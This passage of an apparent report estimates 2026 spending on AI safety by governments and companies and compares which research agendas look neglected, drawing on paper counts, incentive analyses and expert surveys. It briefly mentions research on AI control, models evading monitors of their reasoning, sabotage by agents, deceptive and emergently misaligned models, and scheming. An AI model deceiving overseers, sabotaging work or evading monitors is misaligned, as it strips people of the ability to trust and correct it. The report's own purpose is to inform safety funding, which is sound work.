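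The UK has the best-known institute. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the AI Security Institute. If that money lasted two to three years, it came to £33 million to £50 million a year, or $43 million to $65 million at $1.30 to the pound. As a check, this is $430,000 to $650,000 for each of the institute's 100 or so technical staff, which is a lot for civil servants, but the budget also has to cover policy staff, compute and outside contracts. The 2023 announcement is an uncertain guide to 2026 spending. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* describes the original purpose as communication about risks, international coordination and regulation, whereas much of the institute's later work is technical.

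North American institutes started with much less money. Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 for the body that is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which focuses on testing and standards. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. Both figures date from 2024, and the funding may have changed since.

The staff formula can fill in some of the other rows. At an assumed $200,000 to $300,000 each, the European AI Office's 50 full-time-equivalent staff would cost $10 million to $15 million a year. Nearly all of that would be for enforcement, so it should not be counted as safety research, although the office may also pay outside groups for technical work.

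The New York Times' list has six other countries with institutes. If each institute has ten technical staff, as in the earlier illustration, and each person costs $200,000 to $400,000, together they would cost $12 million to $24 million a year. These figures are only illustrative, and China is the country most likely to make them wrong. Its safety work may take place at several state-funded laboratories and universities, so counting one institute could miss most of it.

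### Public research programmes

Governments also pay universities and nonprofits to do research, and this money is easier to classify than an institute's running costs. The UK's Alignment Project is the most prominent example, but governments provide only part of its £27 million. OpenAI's contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.8 million) makes up about a fifth of the fund. Manifund found no published breakdown by backer.

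That leaves at most about £21 million for governments, and probably much less after subtracting what the other companies and foundations gave. If the fund spends its money over two years and governments provided between a quarter and three quarters of it, their contribution is £3.4 million to £10 million a year, or roughly $4 million to $13 million. Counting the whole fund as British government spending would give about $18 million a year, and would count OpenAI's gift twice if company grants were listed separately.

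ARIA, the British funding agency, launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop mathematical guarantees of how AI systems will behave. Assuming the money is spread over four years, it comes to about $19 million a year. ARIA looks negligible in McAleese's headcount, but it is one of the larger government sources when spending is counted by funder.

ARIA also joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the Cooperative AI Foundation in a 2026 call offering up to $10 million in total for research on the safety of interacting AI systems. Manifund gives no split by funder, so it is best to leave this money out of the government total until the grants appear.

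In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $10 million a year for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the two-year total of $20 million, leaving $7.5 million a year in public money. McAleese added the full $10 million for 2023 to an estimate of about $1 million in ordinary academic funding, and reported $11 million for academic research. That figure works as an estimate of what universities received, but adding it to a list of Open Philanthropy's grants would count Open Philanthropy's contribution to the NSF program twice.

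A newer American programme, AI Forge, pays for university projects on interpretability, robustness and keeping AI systems under control, which clearly count as research. NSF runs it with DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also takes part. Each award in the second round is about $1.5 million for one year. Ten awards would cost about $15 million and twenty about $30 million, so the number of awards matters more than any other unknown in this part of the estimate.

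The Alignment Project, Safeguarded AI and AI Forge together come to roughly $39 million to $62 million a year in government money, assuming ten to twenty AI Forge awards. Research might be a quarter to three quarters of the UK institute's work, though this is a guess. Adding that share of its costs brings the total to about $50 million to $110 million a year.

### Public money without a safety label

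Governments also pay for a lot of university research that isn't described as AI safety. In 2022, Britain's main public research funder announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, enough for at least 500 students. The subjects included health, defence and farming as well as "responsible and trustworthy AI". At £234,000 per student, 25 students working on safety would account for £5.9 million over the life of the programme. But nobody could have made that calculation from the announcement, because a student's topic may become clear only after a year or two.

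McAleese's estimates of academic funding from outside the effective altruism movement ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending mainly on which academics were counted. McAleese chose about $1 million as a cautious best guess, partly because philanthropists already funded most of the well-known groups.

Leech's model allows a different estimate. Its illustrative result was the equivalent of 1,215 full-time academics, or 243 after the discount. Assuming $100,000 per person, including doctoral students, that is $122 million a year before the discount and $24 million after it. The undiscounted figure is what universities spend, because they pay a professor the same salary whether or not the research turns out to help. The discounted figure is closer to the cost of getting the same contribution from dedicated researchers.

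If governments fund about 40% of this work, they spend $49 million or $10 million on it. The 40% is McAleese's figure for the US federal government's share of basic research funding, and it may be too low for countries where governments fund most university research. Any estimate that includes this money should also include companies' unlabelled work.

### Annual ranges

The table summarizes the estimates. Adding up its rows would not give a reliable total, because they mix research with other work and some may overlap. For example, the Alignment Project's public money may come out of the AI Security Institute's budget. The confidence ratings show how likely each range is to contain the true figure for 2026.

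| Spending | Annual range | What it pays for | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | $50m–370m | Research, and possibly product safety and policy | Moderate, because the range is so wide |
| Staff at smaller safety companies | About $22m | Mostly technical work | Low |
| Safety compute at Anthropic | $290m–1.05bn | Whatever Anthropic counts as safety | Low, since it relies on one week |
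| Safety compute at other companies | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Company cash for outside research | $9m–28m | Research | Low to moderate |
| Nvidia's donated compute | Up to $50m | Research on AI agents | Moderate for the pledge, low for its value |
| UK AI Security Institute | $43m–65m | Testing, research and policy | Low, since the budget figure is from 2023 |
| US and Canadian institutes | About $17m | Testing, standards and some research | Low to moderate |
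| European AI Office | $10m–15m | Mostly enforcement | Low |
| Six other national institutes | $12m–24m | Mixed | Very low |
| Public research programmes in the UK and US | $39m–62m | Research | Low |
| Public money for unlabelled university research | $10m–49m | Research with some relevance to safety | Very low |

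## Finding agendas that get little work

Sector totals don't show which problems people are working on. A field could have thousands of researchers but only a handful working on an important agenda. People who look for such gaps usually sort papers by agenda and look for agendas with few papers. But an agenda is neglected only if it gets less work than its importance and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) warrant, and paper counts don't measure either.

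### What a low count can mean

Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, looked neglected in 2024. Delaney and colleagues found only two papers on it from three leading companies over two and a half years, partly because they excluded privacy work on erasing personal data. The 2026 conference study has no category for it. But Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 18 works on unlearning from about a year and estimates that 10 to 50 FTEs work on it. The funders it lists include Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation, the British and Canadian safety institutes, and several companies.

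An agenda may have a low paper count because few people work on it, because its researchers publish somewhere the count doesn't cover, because the topic is new, or because the category is so narrow that most relevant papers are counted in a neighbouring one. Sometimes people have tried an agenda and given up on it. According to Delaney and colleagues, MIRI was long one of the main supporters of agent foundations, the mathematical theory of ideal agents, but moved away from it after becoming pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

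Someone considering whether to fund an agenda can check these possibilities with a few steps:

1. Count its papers in at least two collections, one of which includes reports and blog posts.
2. Estimate how many people work on it, including those who use another name for it.
3. Add up the money, including the cost of company teams.
4. Ask who already has a reason to pay for the work.
5. Ask people who know the agenda what they would expect from more work, such as another $10 million of research.

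An agenda is probably neglected if it has few papers, few people, little money and no natural funder, and experts think more work would help. If only some of these are true, it's worth finding out why before funding the agenda.

People and money are harder to divide by agenda than papers are. Arb Research doesn't add up public funding in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), according to the review's *Methodology* page. The review's estimates of staff numbers are also very wide, such as 2 to 20 full-time equivalents for weak-to-strong generalization, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

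Estimates from different sources may not be comparable either. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, which mostly means training models to give better outputs. That is nearly as many as the 604 technical FTEs that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates for the whole field. Most of the discrepancy probably comes from Arb counting company staff who train models for release, since the whole-field estimate includes only 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined.

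### Eighty papers from three companies

The best-known attempt to find gaps is the study by Delaney and colleagues. They read existing research agendas, consulted experts and settled on 11 approaches to safe AI development. They collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, and assigned each paper to the approach it fit best. The table also shows how they view the companies' incentives and what they forecast.

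| Approach | Papers | Main incentives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive | No big decline |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Attracts staff and may help improve models | No big decline |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows use in high-stakes settings | No big decline |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators | No big decline |
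| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Limiting them may make agents less useful | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | Makes products more reliable | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | Pays off late, if at all | Little growth |
| Unlearning | 2 | Helps with privacy law | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Risks bad publicity and legal liability | Little growth |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Nobody knows whom to blame for a failure | Little growth |
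| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Could allow wider use, but brings little publicity | Some growth |

Safety by design is the search for alternatives to current training methods, such as systems with mathematical guarantees. Model organisms are fairly simple AI systems that researchers build to behave badly so they can study them, much as biologists use mice to study disease. Multi-agent safety deals with harm from interactions between AI systems. Control methods are meant to prevent a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its code.

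The four largest approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers, or 86%. A few misclassified papers could not explain that concentration, but the counts of zero for other approaches are much less reliable.

In the first version of their study, Delaney and colleagues found 61 papers in eight approaches and none in three others, but a fault in their code had excluded some relevant preprints. Their corrected version, finished on 25 September 2024, has 31% more papers and only two empty approaches. In it, they still credit Anthropic with 12 of "17" interpretability papers, although the total is now 19, so that sentence is probably left over from the first version.

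The zero for multi-agent safety is partly a result of how the study searched for papers. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and it had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for behaviour such as cooperation between AI agents. The search missed some of this work because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that senior figures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind sit on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on such problems.

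### What the incentives predict

The incentive analysis is meant to correct for research that companies keep private and to predict what they will do next. It covers reputation, regulation and usefulness for each approach. The predictions are most convincing where a company could lose something by doing the research. For example, if a company builds a deceptive model to study deception, its findings could encourage new regulation. They could also make negligence easier to prove after an accident, because the company would have known how its products might fail.

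In multi-agent safety, no single company has much reason to prevent failures that several companies' systems cause together, because customers and regulators may not know which company to hold responsible. One such failure was the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs interacted in unexpected ways and the stock market briefly lost roughly a trillion dollars in value. Testing different companies' systems together would also require competitors to cooperate, which could raise antitrust concerns.

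However, these arguments can support opposite conclusions. Better interpretability might lead governments to demand explanations that companies would rather not give, or it might benefit the company that understands its models best. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post about the study argued similarly that if model organisms research found it difficult to make a model misbehave, the result would weaken the case for regulation, and companies would be glad to publish it.

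The same commenter also asked why control wasn't on the list of approaches likely to stall, since it had no papers and few obvious incentives. Delaney and colleagues reasoned that control brings companies little benefit but doesn't conflict with their interests, so they expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. The distinction is sensible, but the analysis doesn't measure how strong any incentive is, so other people could reasonably make different forecasts from the same table.

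The study also shows why a well-covered agenda may still need outside money. Companies have good reasons to develop safety evaluations, but also a reason to make them easy to pass. Independent testers who depend on company contracts may have the same incentive. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and philanthropists might usefully support evaluations no matter how many the companies produced. A count that combines all sectors would hide a shortage of evaluations funded from outside the companies.

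### What the companies have published since

Delaney and colleagues' forecast for control was correct. By November 2025, the category was no longer empty. Arb Research lists a control team at Anthropic and a team at Google DeepMind that works on both control and tests of alignment. Anthropic published SHADE-Arena, which evaluates sabotage by AI agents and the monitoring meant to catch it. Google DeepMind published work on whether models can evade monitors that read their written reasoning, and OpenAI published a study of monitoring reasoning models for misbehaviour. OpenAI has since accepted a substantial increase in computing to monitor its own systems, so control now affects how at least one company operates.

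Their forecast for model organisms looks too pessimistic. Anthropic tested lie-detection methods on a collection of dishonest models, and OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Although these papers might be classified under honesty or interpretability instead, they show that researchers at both companies were willing to study misaligned models and publish the results, despite the possible embarrassment.

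Multi-agent safety changed least. Arb Research lists 14 works from Google DeepMind, and judging by their titles, none is mainly about interactions between AI systems. But Google DeepMind has helped fund outside work by joining the 2026 call that offered up to $10 million for this subject. Arb's review stops at the end of November 2025, so it can't show whether the companies' own researchers have published more in the past year.

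### Research on AI in everyday use

Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out research on fixing problems after a model's release. Strauss and colleagues looked for gaps in that research, starting with 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Strauss and colleagues used keywords and a language model to pick out the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a model to sort those into eight categories.

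Companies published mainly in two categories, alignment and testing, and little on policy, the effects of released products, or the safety of AI agents. Strauss and colleagues treat testing as mostly work done before release, which is broadly right but not specific to companies. In a rough check with two language models, they found that 15% to 35% of testing papers dealt substantially with systems in use, and that the split was similar for companies and universities.

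They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "addictive". After dividing credit among authors, they found such words in 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%). These are shares of all generative AI papers, not only those about safety. Another table in the same study gives lower totals, 1,272 and 3,140, apparently counted the same way. Using those would raise the shares to 5% and 7%, with about the same gap.

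Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and to an ideology of concern about existential risk. They don't test either explanation, but their figures allow a partial check. The next table converts the figures into papers per 1,000, so the larger number of university papers doesn't distort the comparison.

| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
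| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Companies are about level with universities on copyright, persuasion and audits, where they should lag most if they were avoiding topics that could embarrass them or help people sue them. The gap comes mainly from medicine, misinformation and finance, where a university can draw on other departments. It also isn't clear that all these papers study risks. Only 18% of the finance papers were about safety, so most of the others probably applied AI to financial problems.

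Research on accuracy fits a commercial explanation better. Companies publish on it twice as often as universities do, and a model that makes fewer mistakes is easier to sell. Without the accuracy papers, the gap between the two groups would widen to about 3% against 5%. Companies therefore seem to favour problems whose solutions improve the product, but there is little evidence here that they avoid research that might expose them to lawsuits. Some of the counts are very small, with only two company papers on copyright.

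Companies also devote a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability than universities do (16% compared with 12%). This is some evidence against the simple view that profit crowds out safety research, but it is consistent with profit affecting the choice of topics.

Universities may neglect released products simply because they lack usage logs, which is a deeper limitation of the comparison. A better test would follow each company's research topics before and after it began selling a product, or compare companies with outside researchers who have the same data. To study released products, universities might need access to logs more than they need grants.

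Research on how chatbots affect their users' behaviour is probably the clearest gap that the study shows. When credit for each paper was divided among its authors, companies accounted for only six papers on persuasion, flattery and similar topics, and universities for 16. None of these papers covered addiction or the relationships that people form with chatbots. Psychologists at other universities may have studied both, so this is a gap at 11 leading AI institutions and not necessarily in research as a whole.

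### Where papers and money disagree

The 2026 conference study covers many more organisations, and its 17 subdomains show a similar concentration.

| Subdomain | Papers | Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
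| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biological risk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

Interpretability and alignment training account for 48% of the 2,328 papers. Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check, accounts for 164 (7%). Only 26 papers are about policy, but most policy researchers have no reason to submit to a machine-learning conference, so the low count doesn't show that AI policy is neglected.

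Control is the best example of an agenda that looks neglected by one measure but not by others. Its nine papers from eight years of conferences would put it among the most neglected agendas in the table. But Redwood Research specialises in control, and Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million for Redwood. Arb Research's review also lists 22 works on control from about a year, more than twice the conference total.

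The review and the conference study differ on control partly because the review includes blog posts and reports, where some control researchers publish. The conference study's control category is also narrow. Each paper goes in only one subdomain, and a method for catching a misbehaving agent could reasonably go under control, monitoring, safeguards or scheming. Those four have 295 papers between them, so the number that bear on control is between nine and 295. Control has a willing funder, but it may still need more organisations because much of the known money goes to one.

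Interpretability has the opposite pattern, with a great many papers and few itemised grants. Since grant lists leave out company salaries, a donor shouldn't treat the small grant total as evidence of neglect. (The 657 papers in the table are not the 657 that *A genealogy of AI safety* found for 2025 alone. The two counts just happen to match.)

AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems can be harmed and what people would owe them, has only two papers. Most definitions of safety exclude it because they concern harm from AI systems, and philosophers are more likely to publish on it in their own journals. Arb Research left AI rights out of its review but lists a model welfare team at Anthropic. None of these sources can show whether there are only two papers at machine-learning conferences because the topic is neglected or because work on it is published elsewhere.

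The review also has problems as a way to compare agendas. Arb Research examined some 3,300 candidate links, kept about 700 and sorted them into roughly 70 agendas, an average of about ten each. The review lists some works under more than one agenda and splits interpretability into many small pieces, so an agenda's count depends heavily on how finely Arb divided the subject. Arb also writes that it mostly captured work on problems that already lend themselves to papers. Errors matter most for small agendas. A commenter whose organisation appeared in the review reported that all three titles listed under its agenda seemed to have been made up by AI.

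High paper counts can also mislead. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, most of which weren't substantive in its compiler's judgment. This is only one person's impression, but an agenda with 200 weak papers could need good work more than one with 20 strong papers. The database would also tend to miss unfashionable agendas, because its compiler began with about 350 papers and then considered only papers that cited at least three of them.

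### What experts would fund

Counting existing work can't show what more work would achieve, so the next step is to ask experts. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 took part. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the areas from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

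Multiplying an area's two average scores gives its "promise". The ranking covers the 76 areas with at least three ratings on both questions.

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new capabilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 6–7 |
| Validating and applying interpretability | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
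| Control | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Model organisms | 22 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 14 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

The results help compare the parts of a large agenda. Interpretability as a whole gets plenty of work, but respondents ranked the validation and application of its methods 13th and the analysis of individual features and circuits 60th. They also disagreed more about feature and circuit analysis than about almost any other area. A donor who dismissed interpretability because of its 657 conference papers could miss a part that deserves more support.

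However, a single person's rating can change the exact ranks a lot. If one of the four people who rated control had scored its importance two points lower, control would have dropped from 15th to about 29th. The five multi-agent areas all ranked between 7th and 18th, but this doesn't necessarily show wide agreement. People chose a broad category and then rated the areas inside it, so the high ranks probably come from the same seven or so people.

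Survey respondents may also favour their own subject. O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each area, and asked them to rate only what they knew. This avoids uninformed answers but makes enthusiastic ratings more likely. One of the main findings, that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, is therefore less surprising.

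The tractability question puts slow or expensive work at a disadvantage. Controlling access to models and securing their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. Two years and $10 million may be too little for that kind of engineering. AI companies have a commercial reason to protect their models, so a donor should check what they already spend before treating this as a gap. The short period may also have lowered the score for agent foundations, since its supporters never expected quick results.

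A high score also doesn't show that an area lacks money. O'Brien and colleagues describe evaluations of dangerous capabilities as underfunded, but they didn't ask respondents how much money any area already had. Control's tractability score is now out of date because respondents judged the effect of an extra $10 million before Redwood's much larger grant.

A later survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, covers 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026 and were asked more directly where resources should go. Of these, 43 wanted more effort on the risk of AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI. Respondents could also name up to three of 14 fields that needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth, compared with about 21% if everyone had picked three at random.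 Advocacy and policy ranked near the top.

These answers come from a narrow group. One critic thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject, and noted that widely read memos at the meeting had argued for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The critic also found the question ambiguous, because some respondents may have imagined a larger budget and others a fixed one. The survey treats technical research as a single field, so a donor can't use it to choose between control and multi-agent safety.

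### Which agendas look neglected on several measures

The next table compares the main candidates. Expert ranks are out of 76, and the money column includes only amounts that funders have announced.

| Agenda | Company papers, 2022–24 | Conference papers, 2019–26 | Works in the 2025 review | Expert rank | Known money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 45 | 12 on theory, 12 on tools | 7–18 | Up to $10m |
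| Control | 0 | 9 | 22 | 15 | Over $70m |
| Model organisms | 1 | 5 | 17 on emergent misalignment | 22 | Unknown |
| Agent foundations | At most 2 | 27 | 10 | 53 and 59 | Unknown |
| Unlearning | 2 | No category | 18 | No clear match | Unknown |
| AI welfare | Not covered | 2 | Not covered | Not ranked | Unknown |

Multi-agent safety is the best candidate for a neglected agenda. It makes up 2% of the conference papers, companies have weak incentives to pursue it, and the experts who rated it thought more money would help. Strauss and colleagues, who used a different sample and definition, also found that companies published very little on the safety of AI agents. The evidence would be stronger with a headcount and a search of Google DeepMind's papers that didn't depend on first authors or title keywords. If that search found a lot of relevant work labeled as game theory, multi-agent safety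 would look less neglected.

Agent foundations also gets little work, but the experts gave it low scores and one of its main supporters has moved on. Whether it is neglected depends mostly on how much you value research that may take more than two years to produce results. Model organisms research was easier to call neglected in 2024 than it is now, because work on emergent misalignment has grown quickly and companies have joined in.

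Research on chatbots' effects on their users doesn't fit the table because most of these studies don't count it separately. It may still belong near the top of a donor's list, because Strauss and colleagues found few papers on it and companies have little to gain by publishing evidence that their products are addictive. The experts' third-ranked area includes evaluating persuasion, but also covers deception, scheming and models' awareness of their own situation. A donor would first need to find out whether researchers can get the usage data, since a grant to someone without it might produce only another laboratory study.
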